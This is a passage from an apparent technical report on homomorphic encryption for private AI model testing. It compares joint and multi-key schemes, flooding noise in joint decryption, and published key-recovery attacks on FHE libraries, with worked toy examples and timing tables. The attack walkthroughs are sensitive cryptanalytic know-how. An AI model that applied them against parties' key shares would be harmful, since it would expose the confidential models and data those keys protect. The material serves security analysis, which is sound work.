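The last term depends on s₁s₂, which neither party can compute. Later in the calculation, both ciphertexts have all three entries filled, so their product also contains s₁² and s₂². Each party can publish a relinearisation key for its own square without help. In a threshold scheme, the parties exchange messages in two rounds to create the key for s₁s₂. Chen and colleagues found a way for the computer to build that key from material each party published separately in advance.

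The method needs both parties to use the same public random value a. The evaluator's public key is b₂ = −a·s₂ + noise. The owner picks a temporary secret r₁ and publishes

u₁ = r₁·a + s₁·w + noise,

where w is a scaling factor, as in the threshold protocol. It also publishes an encryption (v, v′) of r₁ under its own key, so that v + v′·s₁ = r₁ + noise. Multiplying u₁ by s₂ gives r₁·a·s₂ + s₁s₂·w, up to noise. Since a·s₂ is about −b₂, this is roughly s₁s₂·w − r₁·b₂. The unwanted part, r₁·b₂, is what comes out when someone multiplies the encryption of r₁ by the public b₂. Adding the two gives

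b₂v + b₂v′·s₁ + u₁·s₂ ≈ s₁s₂·w.

The triple (b₂v, b₂v′, u₁) is therefore an encryption of s₁s₂·w under the two keys, and the computer can assemble it while both parties are offline. As before, the computer multiplies by b₂ one small digit at a time to limit the noise.

### The price of the second key

With k keys, a ciphertext has k + 1 polynomials instead of the usual two. An owner and an evaluator would therefore have ciphertexts with three polynomials, making them 50% larger. Rotation time is roughly proportional to k. Multiplication time gets closer to being proportional to k² as k grows, because the computer has to process every pair of keys. Chen and colleagues measured the following times on one laptop thread, using polynomials with 16,384 coefficients.

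| Keys | Polynomials per ciphertext | BFV multiplication | CKKS multiplication | CKKS rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110 ms | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 257 ms | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 717 ms | 521 ms | 95 ms |
| 8 | 9 | 2,350 ms | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

Across the three parameter sizes they tried, BFV multiplication took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long with two keys as with one, and CKKS multiplication took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long. They caution that the one-key timings are only a reference point, since the schemes also differ in noise and features. The timings are still a fair guide to how much time a joint key would save, because computation under a joint key is ordinary single-key computation.

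They also ran a small version of the test that an owner and an evaluator would need. A model provider encrypted a neural network under one key, a data owner encrypted an image of a handwritten digit under another, and a server with neither key classified the image in 1.8 seconds. Accuracy was about 98.4%, the same as without encryption. The network had only about 55,000 weights and used squaring in place of the usual activation functions, so the timing is a poor guide to how long a language model would take. The test does show that the arrangement works from start to finish and that the two parties need no contact before the result is ready.

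### Decryption is still joint

To read the result, the owner returns c₁·s₁ plus noise, and the evaluator returns c₂·s₂ plus noise. Anyone can then add both values to c₀. The steps are the same in a threshold scheme, except that both parties apply their shares to the same entry.

López-Alt and colleagues prove that, in general, the server cannot read the results without the parties' help. If it could, it could keep the encrypted model, substitute its own questions and read the answers as often as it liked. The ciphertext would then be an obfuscated program, which anyone could run without being able to inspect it, and general obfuscation of that strength is known to be impossible.

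The partial decryptions still need flooding noise to hide the keys and the ciphertext noise. Mukherjee and Wichs add enough to prove that anyone who knows the result and all the other keys could simulate a party's partial decryption without that party's key. The proof covers only one unknown key at a time, which is enough for the owner and the evaluator because each lacks only the other's key.

The padded format has a flaw that can reveal a party's value to an outside server that knows neither key. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found it in systems that only add ciphertexts, in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. In the toy sum above, the middle entry, 312, is unchanged from the owner's original ciphertext. Suppose the owner returns 3 × 312 + 2 = 938. A server that kept the original pair (265, 312) can compute 265 + 938 = 1203,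 which wraps to 203, and read off the owner's value, 2. It should have learned only the total, 6. More flooding noise doesn't help, because noise small enough to leave the sum readable also leaves the 2 readable.

In a model test, the computer multiplies the two parties' data together, which changes the entries, so this direct subtraction fails. But if three evaluators each encrypted a private score under their own key and added the scores up to publish a total, every participant could read every score. Wu and colleagues propose that each party publish an encrypted random mask with its data. The computer uses the masks to fill the zeros, and the masks cancel only when all the partial decryptions are combined. In their federated learning system, where clients train a shared model on local data, this less than doubled running time and traffic.

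### Changing partners and stored models

Multi-key schemes are most useful when the parties change, because a joint key is tied to the group that made it. Aloufi, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, point out that changing the group means repeating the set-up and re-encrypting all the input data. If a second evaluator arrives a month after the first, the owner has to make a new joint key with it and encrypt the model again. The second evaluator could avoid this by encrypting under the old key, but then the owner and the first evaluator could together decrypt the second evaluator's questions.

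With separate keys, the second evaluator publishes its own keys and uses the encrypted model that is already on the server. For the parameters in the table, its evaluation key takes 59 milliseconds to generate and occupies 21 MB. Past evaluators don't slow down later ones, because a computation's running time depends on the keys involved in it, and each test involves just two.

This saves more for larger models. The 55,000-weight network took up 18.5 MB when encrypted, or more than 300 bytes per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights would take up over two terabytes, so its owner would rather encrypt and upload it once than do so for each evaluator.

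A fixed group can keep using a joint key. The threshold scheme in Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026), *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*, allows unlimited reuse of the public key, but the system makes new keys for every round of training to defend against an attacker who collects partial decryptions from different subsets of the parties to recover key shares. The attack needs more than one subset able to decrypt, so it doesn't arise when there are two parties and both must take part. Renewal adds little work in that system because the clients encrypt new data every round anyway, but an owner with a stored model would have to encrypt the whole model again.

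Separate keys are less useful when the owner runs the test on its own machines with unencrypted weights. Only the evaluator's inputs are then encrypted, so the evaluator's key alone can decrypt the result and the owner loses its veto. The owner could restore the veto by adding an encryption of zero under its own key to the result before handing it over. The score would stay the same, but decrypting it would require both keys. This step is unnecessary with a joint key.

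Both designs normally rely on a shared random string, the public value a. In a threshold scheme, the two parties can choose it together. In a multi-key scheme, the owner has to use it before later evaluators join, so it should come from a source they can check afterwards, such as a hash of a public text. *Multi-key Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Interactive Setup in the Plain Model* (Min, Park and Song, 2026) removes the need for a shared string and shows how to convert BGV, BFV, CKKS and TFHE to its method.

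### Hybrids and newer designs

The two designs can be combined. Aloufi and colleagues describe hybrids in which people who always work together share a threshold key, and the group acts as one party in a multi-key scheme. Three evaluators on a standing panel could do this. The panel and the owner would then have two keys between them instead of four, and by the timings above a CKKS multiplication would take about 165 milliseconds instead of 521. *Threshold Multi-Key FHE and Applications to Round-Optimal MPC* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2018) describes a different combination, in which parties with independent keys can decrypt when only some of them are present. That would help a large panel with absent members, but it is no use to an owner who insists on a veto.

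Other work tries to reduce the overhead. In the older bit-by-bit schemes, each user has to supply many extra encryptions so that the computer can expand the ciphertexts. *Key lifting* (Dai, Wu and Feng, 2022) reduces that number so that it grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Previously, it also grew with the sixth power of the security parameter and the fourth power of the circuit's depth. The scheme also avoids flooding noise at decryption by relying on a finer analysis of bell-shaped noise and on the encryption's ability to withstand some leakage. *Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Dai, Wu and Feng, 2025) returns to the problem of flooding, because it makes the ciphertext modulus exponentially larger than in a single-key scheme.

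*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes a narrower protocol that computes only sums and averages. It could combine the scores of several evaluators but not run the model that produced them. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, without a joint public key, after a light set-up in which the clients exchange additive shares. The protocol tracks the ciphertext noise and cancels it during decryption, so the protective noise can be as small as the noise in an ordinary ciphertext, whereas conventional flooding can easily double the amount of data sent. The proof assumes that every party follows the protocol.

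### One test or many

For a single test between an owner and an evaluator who already know each other, a joint key is usually the better choice. It requires a few extra messages at the start, but every multiplication then runs at single-key speed. Park, van Leeuwen and Zajonc argue that multi-key encryption is better in the two-key case, where a client and a model provider hold keys and a server holds none, because it needs no interaction and its ciphertexts remain small enough. Their argument is persuasive for a service with many casual users, or for a test so small that tripling the multiplication time hardly matters. But two organisations that have negotiated a test can manage a short key-generation protocol, and for a large model the slower multiplication would delay them far more.

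A multi-key scheme is the right choice when many evaluators will test an encrypted model over several years, or a hybrid if some of them form a standing group. The owner encrypts the model once, and evaluators can join or leave without changing each other's keys. But the owner uses the same secret key in every decryption, and evaluators could pool the partial decryptions they receive, so the noise protecting that key must be large enough for all the tests combined. If the owner made a fresh joint key with each evaluator, the noise would only have to cover that evaluator's tests.

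## How do two parties decrypt together, and why must they add noise?

Whether the owner and the evaluator share a joint key or keep separate ones, each applies its own secret to the score ciphertext and sends out the result, called a partial decryption. This takes one round of messages and little computation. Without added noise, a partial decryption reveals the key share used to compute it, and even the sum of the two reveals the joint key. The parties prevent this by adding flooding noise, which must be so large that they have to account for it when choosing the parameters of the whole test.

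### A score of 3

Let the modulus q be 1024 and the scaling factor Δ be 256, so messages can range from 0 to 3. The owner's key share is 5 and the evaluator's is −2, so the joint key s is 3. This example returns to the first section's convention, b = a·s + Δm + e, in which the parties subtract the mask a·s. Suppose the score m is 3, the public value a is 417 and the ciphertext noise e is 2. Then b = 1251 + 768 + 2 = 2021, which wraps to 997, and the score ciphertext is (417, 997).

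The owner computes 417 × 5 = 2085, which wraps to 37. The evaluator computes 417 × (−2) = −834, which wraps to 190. Subtracting both from b gives 997 − 37 − 190 = 770. Dividing by 256 gives 3.01, which rounds to 3.

Because everyone knows a, which is 417 here, the evaluator can work out the owner's share from the owner's message, 37. The inverse of 417 modulo 1024 is 609, because 417 × 609 = 253,953, one more than a multiple of 1024. The evaluator multiplies 37 by 609 to get 22,533, which is 5 modulo 1024. That 5 is the owner's share, and by combining it with its own share, the evaluator can decrypt anything encrypted under the joint key.

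In a real scheme a share has thousands of coefficients, so the attacker solves a system of linear equations instead of doing one multiplication. Passelègue and Stehlé note in *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that Gaussian elimination solves this system once the attacker has enough partial decryptions. In ring-based schemes, one ciphertext normally supplies as many equations as the share has coefficients, so a single partial decryption without added noise can be enough to recover the share.

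The parties therefore add noise to their messages before sending them. If the owner adds 19 and the evaluator adds −31, their messages become 56 and 159, and 997 − 56 − 159 = 782. Dividing by 256 gives 3.05, so the score is still 3. Multiplying the owner's message by 609 now gives 312 instead of the share, 5. This example is too small to be secure. Someone who knew that the share was a single digit and the noise at most 31 could try every digit and find that only 5 fits. With thousands of coefficients, there are far too many possibilities. Recovering the share from a and the noisy product is then the same ring-learning-with-errors problem that protects the public key.

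### Who reads the score

Either party can compute the final sum. If only the evaluator should learn the score, the owner sends its message and the evaluator keeps its own. If both should learn it, whichever party receives the other's message first can read the score and then refuse to send its own. Asharov and colleagues can prevent this only if fewer than half of the parties misbehave, so with two parties, neither can misbehave.

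The parties can also deliver the score to someone else, such as a regulator. In *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021), each party encrypts its partial decryption under the recipient's public key. Adding these encryptions to the score ciphertext turns it into one that the recipient can decrypt alone, so neither the owner nor the evaluator has to see the score. *HE-OFT* uses the same kind of key switch to return its predicted labels. The recipient sees the ciphertext noise when it decrypts, so the parties need to add large noise here too.

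### What the ciphertext noise gives away

Hiding each party's share from the other would not be enough to protect the joint key. Suppose a sealed machine took the bare partial decryptions, 37 and 190, and published only the final 770. The score is 3, so anyone can subtract 768 and see that the ciphertext noise was 2. Subtracting the message and noise from b gives 997 − 770 = 227, which is a·s. Multiplying 227 by 609 and wrapping gives 3, the whole joint key.

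Someone who decrypts with an ordinary key also sees the noise, but they already have the key. In a threshold scheme, nobody is supposed to have the whole key. Rounding doesn't help, because the parties see the unrounded number when they combine their messages, before they round it. *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues) calls revealing that number "fatal for security", and its protocol rounds inside a secure computation instead. *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues) shows that the existing threshold versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS would be insecure without added noise.

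Each party must therefore add enough noise to hide both its key share and the ciphertext noise. A small amount would hide the key share, but the added noise must be large enough to drown out the ciphertext noise, which is why cryptographers call it flooding noise.

A party's flooding noise doesn't hide the ciphertext noise from that party, because it can remove what it added. In the example, the combined value exceeds 768 by 14. The evaluator knows that it added −31, so it can correct for that and get −17, which is the ciphertext noise of 2 minus the owner's 19. Only the owner's noise then hides the 2 from the evaluator. Each party must therefore add enough noise to hide the ciphertext noise without the other's help.

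The ciphertext noise can also leak information about the model. If the owner multiplies an encrypted number with noise 2 by a plaintext weight of 7, the product has noise 14. An evaluator that encrypted the number knows much of the randomness behind the 2, so it could learn something about the 7 from seeing the 14, even if the weight hardly affected the score. Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe this as a possible side channel for a curious recipient, and say it is an open question how much anyone could extract from it.

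Passelègue and Stehlé give a cleaner example, in which the computer evaluates x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ on encrypted inputs. The result is 0 whether the four inputs are all 0 or are 100, 100, 100 and −100, but the noise is very different. Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies each one's noise by the other's message, so the second set of inputs produces noise on the order of a hundred times that of the inputs, while the first leaves only a little. Anyone who could see the noise could tell which set the computer had used. Adding up many such expressions widens the difference in noise.

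Two models with the same score could also differ in this way, and a modest amount of flooding noise would not hide the difference. Cryptographers had already proved that CKKS needs noise on the order of 2^(λ/4) for λ bits of security, or 2³² at 128 bits, when the computation itself adds no randomness. Passelègue and Stehlé point out that the proof uses only how noise grows in a multiplication, so it also applies to BFV.

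### How much noise is enough

Suppose the ciphertext noise is 2 and a party adds a random whole number from −100 to 100, each equally likely. The total lies between −98 and 102. If the ciphertext noise were 0, the total would lie between −100 and 100. The two ranges share 199 of their 201 values, and someone who sees a shared value learns nothing about which case it was. Only 101 and 102 reveal that the noise was 2, and they come up about 1% of the time.

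This 1% is the statistical distance between the two cases, which is the largest advantage anyone can have in telling them apart, however much computing power they use. Asharov and colleagues' general result, the "smudging lemma", is that this distance is negligible if the ciphertext noise is negligible compared with the range of the added noise. They credit the technique to earlier work by Bendlin and Damgård.

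Many schemes draw the noise from a bell curve instead of a flat range. If the ciphertext noise is at most B and the bell curve has standard deviation σ, the distance for one coefficient is at most B/σ. A ciphertext has n coefficients, each with its own noise, and the distances add up to at most

nB/σ.

Suppose n = 2¹⁴ (16,384 coefficients) and the ciphertext noise is at most B = 2²⁰ (about a million). To keep the distance to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, the parties need σ to be at least 2¹⁴ × 2²⁰ × 2⁴⁰ = 2⁷⁴. Each party's flooding noise is then typically 2⁵⁴ times as large as the bound on the noise it hides.

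As a rule of thumb, Mouchet and colleagues set the variance of the flooding noise to 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise. With λ = 128, its standard deviation is 2⁶⁴ times as large. If B is six standard deviations of the ciphertext noise, a common convention, the bound gives a distance of about 2⁻⁴⁷ for the same n, so their rule is somewhat more cautious than the worked case. Both approaches require knowing how noisy the score ciphertext is. The parties can calculate a bound on that noise beforehand from the agreed computation, but if it is too low for the ciphertext they actually decrypt, they have less protection than they think.

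### Faking a partial decryption

Cryptographers use this bound to prove that a partial decryption reveals nothing beyond the score. They describe a simulator, a program that is given the score and the evaluator's key share but not the owner's. If the simulator can produce a message that the evaluator could not distinguish from the owner's real one, the evaluator could have made such a message itself, so it learns nothing from the real one beyond the score. A scheme with a proof of this kind has simulation security.

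The simulator starts from b and removes everything it can calculate:

b − a·s₂ − Δm = a·s₁ + e.

It then adds fresh flooding noise. The owner's real message is a·s₁ plus flooding noise, so the fake and real messages differ only by the ciphertext noise e, which the flooding hides. In the toy example, the simulator computes 997 − 190 − 768 = 39. If it draws the same flooding noise as the owner did, 19, its message is 58, while the owner's was 56. At a realistic scale, nobody could use such a difference to tell the fake message from the real one, except with probability nB/σ.

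The second half of the proof shows that the ciphertexts of the questions and weights reveal nothing about their contents. Once the simulator has replaced the owner's messages, decryption no longer uses the owner's share, so the share appears only in the public key and the evaluation keys. The result then follows from the usual lattice assumption.

The argument treats the score as public, so it does not limit what the score itself reveals about the model or the questions. The score here includes everything in the score ciphertext. If the computer adds up 200 marks by rotating them, it may leave partial sums in the other positions, and the parties would decrypt those too unless the computer first set them to zero. The argument also requires that the ciphertext came from the agreed computation and that the evaluator sent an honest partial decryption. Flooding noise does not help detect a substituted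 ciphertext or prevent a party from altering the score by sending a false partial decryption.

### Room in the modulus

Drawing large random numbers takes almost no time. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed a joint decryption with flooding noise for 16 parties, using ciphertexts of 16,384 coefficients and a 240-bit modulus. Each party's step took 2.5 seconds on one processor thread for about 1.6 million numbers, or 100 ciphertexts. That is about 25 milliseconds per ciphertext, and a test score needs only one ciphertext.

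Most of the overhead from flooding arises before decryption, because every ciphertext in the computation needs enough room for the noise that the parties add at the end. To count correct answers out of 200, BFV can use messages modulo t = 256. It decrypts correctly if the total noise stays below q/(2t), which is q/512 here. With ciphertext noise of 2²⁰ and no flooding, q must be more than 2²⁹. With flooding, two parties each add noise with a standard deviation of 2⁷⁴. Allowing for eight standard deviations of their sum gives just under 2⁷⁸, so q must be about 2⁸⁷, which is 58 bits more than without flooding.

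Libraries usually split a long modulus into several primes that each fit in a machine word, so an extra 58 bits adds roughly one prime, which every addition and multiplication must then process. This could double the work or more for a very shallow computation, but it adds about 7% for a deep one whose modulus is already 800 bits.

A longer modulus also makes the encryption easier to break if nothing else changes, because the noise in a fresh ciphertext becomes smaller relative to the modulus. Mouchet and colleagues explain that a larger n restores the security but makes polynomial multiplication take considerably more computation. Since n is normally a power of two, raising it means at least doubling it. Standard tables allow a modulus of up to 438 bits for n = 2¹⁴ at 128-bit security. A test that needed 400 bits would need 458 with flooding, so the parties would have to move to n = 2¹⁵.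 That doubles the length of every polynomial and slightly more than doubles the time to multiply two of them. A test that needed only 300 bits could add flooding and keep n = 2¹⁴. The extra computation that flooding requires therefore depends a good deal on how close the test's modulus already is to the limit for its n.

The bitwise scheme TFHE is fast because its parameters are small, but they leave no room for flooding noise. The best earlier protocol, according to Zyskind and colleagues, bootstraps the result into a ciphertext with much larger parameters just before decryption. The main computation keeps its small parameters, but each decryption takes hundreds of milliseconds on a 128-core machine. That delay is a serious burden for a service that decrypts all day, but hardly matters to two organisations that want one score.

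### Counting the releases

The bound nB/σ covers one decryption. If the parties decrypt Q ciphertexts with the same key shares, the distances add up, and the bound becomes QnB/σ. With σ = 2⁷⁴ as before, about a thousand releases (2¹⁰) would raise the bound from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻³⁰. To keep it at 2⁻⁴⁰, the parties would need σ = 2⁸⁴.

Each doubling of the number of releases thus uses one more bit of the modulus. Planning for a million releases instead of one takes only 20 more bits, so two parties who are unsure how many scores they will want can choose a high number. They have to choose it before they make their keys, because the modulus is fixed at that point. Each decrypted ciphertext counts as one release, so 50 subscores packed into one ciphertext use one release, and 200 separately decrypted answers use 200.

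Adding up the distances gives a cautious bound. If the parties decrypted the same ciphertext repeatedly with fresh noise and the evaluator averaged the results, the flooding noise would shrink only by the square root of the number of repetitions. In the example, it would take about 2¹⁰⁸ decryptions to bring it down to the size of the ciphertext noise. The bound is still the safer basis for choosing parameters, because it holds against every way of combining the releases, not just averaging.

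### Exact and approximate scores

In BFV, BGV and TFHE, rounding removes the flooding noise together with the ciphertext noise, so the score stays exact. In CKKS both remain in the result. If the two parties add d₁ and d₂, the decrypted value is off by roughly

(e + d₁ + d₂)/Δ,

apart from the signs of d₁ and d₂, which don't affect its size. With the numbers above, the total noise can reach 2⁷⁸. A scaling factor of 2⁴⁰, which is ordinary for CKKS, would make the error as large as 2³⁸ in a score that cannot exceed 200.

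The parties can fix this with a larger scaling factor, Δ. To get the score right to the nearest whole number, the error must be less than a half, so Δ must be at least 2⁷⁹. The modulus must then be about 2⁸⁸ to hold the signed product of Δ and the largest score, which is one bit more than BFV needed for the same count. Ten more binary digits after the point would require about ten more bits of modulus.

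At least for averages, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues dispute Checri and colleagues' argument that flooding would hurt threshold CKKS more than the exact schemes because the noise would ruin its precision. When they required the same number of correct bits from threshold BFV and threshold CKKS, the two needed similar moduli over much of the range, and CKKS did better at very high precision. For 60 bits of precision and 32 parties, BFV needed a 280-bit modulus and took 8.7 seconds for a full round, while CKKS needed a 259-bit modulus and took 8 seconds. They attribute CKKS's advantage to a rounding error in the original version of BFV decryption, which a small change to the scheme would remove.

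Their comparison covers only additions, though, and a model test requires many multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication in CKKS uses up roughly one scaling factor's worth of modulus. If flooding forces Δ from 40 bits up to 79 throughout, each level of depth uses about twice as much modulus, whereas BFV needs its extra 58 bits only once. The parties cannot easily avoid this by computing with a small Δ and enlarging it just before decryption, because that enlarges the ciphertext noise by the same factor, and the flooding noise must grow with it. Checri and colleagues' worry therefore still seems right for deep computations, and it is a reason to convert the result into an exact form before releasing it, if the conversion takes little enough computation.

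### Any two of three

If the owner and the evaluator bring in a neutral third party and let any two of the three decrypt, they must handle the noise more carefully. In the earlier example of Shamir sharing, three people held the shares 27, 47 and 67 of the secret 7, modulo 101. The first two recover the secret by multiplying their shares by the weights 2 and −1 and adding the results, but the first and third need the weights 3/2 and −1/2.

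Arithmetic modulo 101 has no fractions, so 51 takes the place of one half, because twice 51 is 102, which wraps to 1. The weights 3/2 and −1/2 therefore become 52 and 50. They recover the secret, since 52 × 27 + 50 × 67 = 4754, which wraps to 7. But the weights also multiply the noise in the partial decryptions. A noise of 1 in the first person's partial decryption becomes 52, about half the modulus, which is too large for the message to be recovered. Cryptographers call the weights Lagrange coefficients, and with a modulus used in practice they can be hundreds of bits long.

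One remedy is to clear the denominators. If the first person uses even noise, say 2, multiplying it by the weight gives 104, which wraps to 3. This equals 2 × 3/2, so the noise stays small. For N parties, multiplying all the flooding noise by (N!)² always cancels the fractions, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. For three parties the factor is 36. The ciphertext noise must also be a multiple of 36, because otherwise the flooding would not hide its remainder after division by 36.

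With N parties, weighting multiplies the noise by at most (N!)³. For three parties this factor is 216, so the scheme needs fewer than ten extra bits of modulus. For ten parties it needs more than 65, and the number of extra bits grows slightly faster than N.

The other remedy is to share the key so that the only weights are 0 and 1. For any two of three people, a dealer can split the secret afresh for each pair. With the secret 7 and the modulus 101, the first and second person might get 20 and 88, the first and third 61 and 47, and the second and third 35 and 73. Each pair of numbers adds up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each person holds two numbers, which look random and reveal nothing about the secret, and any two people use the numbers made for their pair. Since the parties only add, the weights never enlarge the noise. This is convenient for three parties, but in the general construction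 for N parties, the size of each share grows at least as fast as N⁴.

A third idea would leak most of each party's key share. Each party would send noisy versions of its partial decryption multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The person combining them could then build the weight 52 as 32 + 16 + 4, adding three small noises instead of multiplying one noise by 52. But that person could build any other multiple in the same way. In the first example, where a was 417, an attacker could add the versions for 512, 64, 32 and 1 to get 609 times the partial decryption. Multiplying by 609 cancels a, leaving the key share plus a little noise. Shamir shares are spread over the whole range of the modulus, so a little noise hides only their last few digits.

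Passelègue's shortcut avoids all of this if the parties know beforehand who will decrypt, because those parties can then apply their weights before adding noise. In the example, the first person's share becomes 52 × 27, which wraps to 91, and the third person's becomes 17. These are ordinary additive shares of 7, and the noise is no larger than in a two-party scheme. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2022) extends the 2021 scheme to any t of N parties without a trusted dealer. *HE-OFT* adopts this design, but its implementation requires every party to take part. The shortcut seems the most practical choice for three organisations that have arranged a test, because they can easily agree on who will decrypt before anyone sends a message.

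## What goes wrong when too little noise is added?

Large flooding noise requires a longer modulus and slows the whole test, so developers have a reason to use less or none. In 2024, two groups of cryptographers showed how much an attacker can learn from decrypted results when nothing hides the ciphertext noise. One group recovered secret keys from several widely used libraries, usually in less than an hour on a laptop.

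### Security against someone who sees results

The usual security standard for public-key encryption is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and should do no better than chance at guessing which. The attacker can encrypt any message but never sees a decryption. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that this standard is enough against a server that handles only ciphertexts. It doesn't cover parties who decrypt together without knowing the joint key.

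In 2021, Li and Micciancio tested whether seeing decryptions can help an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation. Such an attacker can already work out the result, so decrypting it should reveal nothing new. The test used a stricter security definition, IND-CPA^D, in which the attacker also sees some decryptions. The definition is a game against a challenger, who holds the secret key and secretly flips a coin at the start.

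1. The challenger gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation keys.
2. The attacker submits a pair of messages. The challenger encrypts the first if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
3. The attacker names a function and some of its ciphertexts. The challenger computes the function on them, and records what it would give for the first messages and for the second.
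4. The attacker asks for the decryption of any ciphertext on record. The challenger agrees only if the two recorded messages are equal, because otherwise the answer would give away the coin.
5. After as many such requests as it likes, in any order, the attacker guesses the coin. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

In step 4, the challenger returns the decryption algorithm's output, even if it differs from the recorded message. The attacks exploit these differences, because the attacker would learn nothing new if the output always matched the message.

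### From CKKS to the exact schemes

In CKKS, decryption returns the message plus noise, so the result almost never equals the message exactly. In Li and Micciancio's attack, the attacker encrypts 0 and asks for the decryption, which is the noise itself. The attacker can then compute the key from the noise, using the algebra shown earlier. Li and Micciancio demonstrated the attack on most of the main CKKS libraries.

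Exact schemes such as BFV, BGV and TFHE round the noise away, and Li and Micciancio wrote that for exact schemes the new definition was "perfectly equivalent" to the old one. This reassured people too much, as Stehlé (2024) explains in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, because the equivalence holds only if decryption practically never fails. Most libraries accepted failure probabilities between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁵⁰, often estimated by rule of thumb, because this allowed smaller and faster parameters. Failures that rare are tolerable when they happen by chance, but an attacker who chooses the computation can cause them deliberately.

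Two papers made this point independently in early 2024, one by Checri and colleagues and one by Stehlé with Cheon, Choe, Passelègue and Suvanto.

### Reading the noise from decryption errors

The attack by Checri and colleagues needs only additions. Suppose the modulus is 1024, each message is a single bit, and the scaling factor is 512. A ciphertext decrypts to 0 while the size of its noise is below 256, and to 1 when the noise is somewhat larger. The joint key is 3, as in the previous section. The attacker encrypts 0 under the joint public key and gets (417, 230). The noise is 3, because 417 × 3 wraps to 227 and 230 is 3 more than that, but the attacker doesn't know this yet.

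Adding the ciphertext to itself doubles the noise and leaves the message at 0. After six doublings the noise is 192 and the ciphertext still decrypts to 0, but after a seventh it is 384 and the ciphertext decrypts to 1. The size of the original noise was therefore between 256/128 = 2 and 256/64 = 4. The attacker can make any multiple of the ciphertext by adding up doubled ciphertexts, and finds by binary search that 85 copies decrypt to 0 and 86 copies to 1. The size of the noise is therefore between 2.98 and 3.01, so the noise is either 3 or −3.

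The attacker compares ciphertexts to find out whether their noises have the same sign. Suppose a second encryption of 0 has noise of size 5, and the sum of 51 copies still decrypts to 0. The attacker adds these copies to the 85 copies of the first encryption. The result decrypts to 1 if the noises have the same sign, because their total size is 510, and to 0 if the signs differ, because the noises cancel. The attacker keeps only ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign as the first one's, until it has as many ciphertexts as the key has coefficients.

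The attack then solves the resulting linear equations twice, once assuming that every noise term is positive and once assuming that every noise term is negative. The toy key has a single coefficient, so one ciphertext is enough. The inverse of 417 is 609, so positive noise gives (230 − 3) × 609, which wraps to 3, and negative noise gives (230 + 3) × 609, which wraps to 585. The attacker tries both candidate keys on fresh encryptions of 0, and only the real key decrypts all of them to 0.

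The IND-CPA^D game allows every request in this attack. Checri and colleagues say that the attack typically needs up to around a million decryptions and takes under an hour on an average laptop, although some of their OpenFHE runs took longer.

| Library and scheme | Coefficients in the key | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 1,024 | 223,098 | 0.4 s |
| SEAL, BGV | 4,096 | 661,647 | 52 s |
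| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 4,096 | 1,071,497 | 6 min 40 s |
| Lattigo, BFV, five parties | 4,096 | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 8,192 | 3,357,143 | 19 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 16,384 | 3,475,514 | 68 min 50 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |

HElib was the only library that resisted the attack. It keeps a running upper bound on each ciphertext's noise and blocks decryption when the bound gets too high, before an attacker can cause an error. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the possible noise values.

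Stehlé's group found a faster attack on OpenFHE's BFV. With their parameters, the scaling factor was about 2⁴⁴, so doubling an encryption of 0 44 times moved the noise into the message's position. Decryption then returned the original noise, and a single decryption was enough to recover the key. OpenFHE's estimate of the chance of an error, about 2⁻²²⁷, was based on the assumption that 44 additions multiply the noise by 44. The noise actually grows by a factor of 2⁴⁴ when each addition doubles the previous result.

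Other attacks are much less practical. Stehlé's group estimated that an attack on the default settings of TFHE-rs, a TFHE library, would need about 65,000 years of processor time to collect enough decryption errors.

### Why a threshold party is in the attacker's position

After Li and Micciancio's attack, CKKS co-designer Cheon and two colleagues asked why anyone would encrypt a computation and then make its output public. The question is fair when one client uses a cloud server, but Stehlé answers that in a threshold scheme the parties share the key, decrypt together and all learn the result.

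An owner or an evaluator can encrypt any data it chooses under the joint public key, compute on the ciphertexts and, if the other party cooperates, see the results decrypted. The IND-CPA^D game gives an attacker these same abilities. Each party holds only a share of the secret key, and the attack would let it recover the rest.

Small amounts of flooding noise did little to protect Lattigo's threshold mode. Up to version 4, users could set the flooding noise to zero, in which case the attack worked without changes. Version 5 used a default standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as that of the errors sampled for a fresh encryption. With that default and five parties, the attack needed only 6% more decryptions than against a single key.

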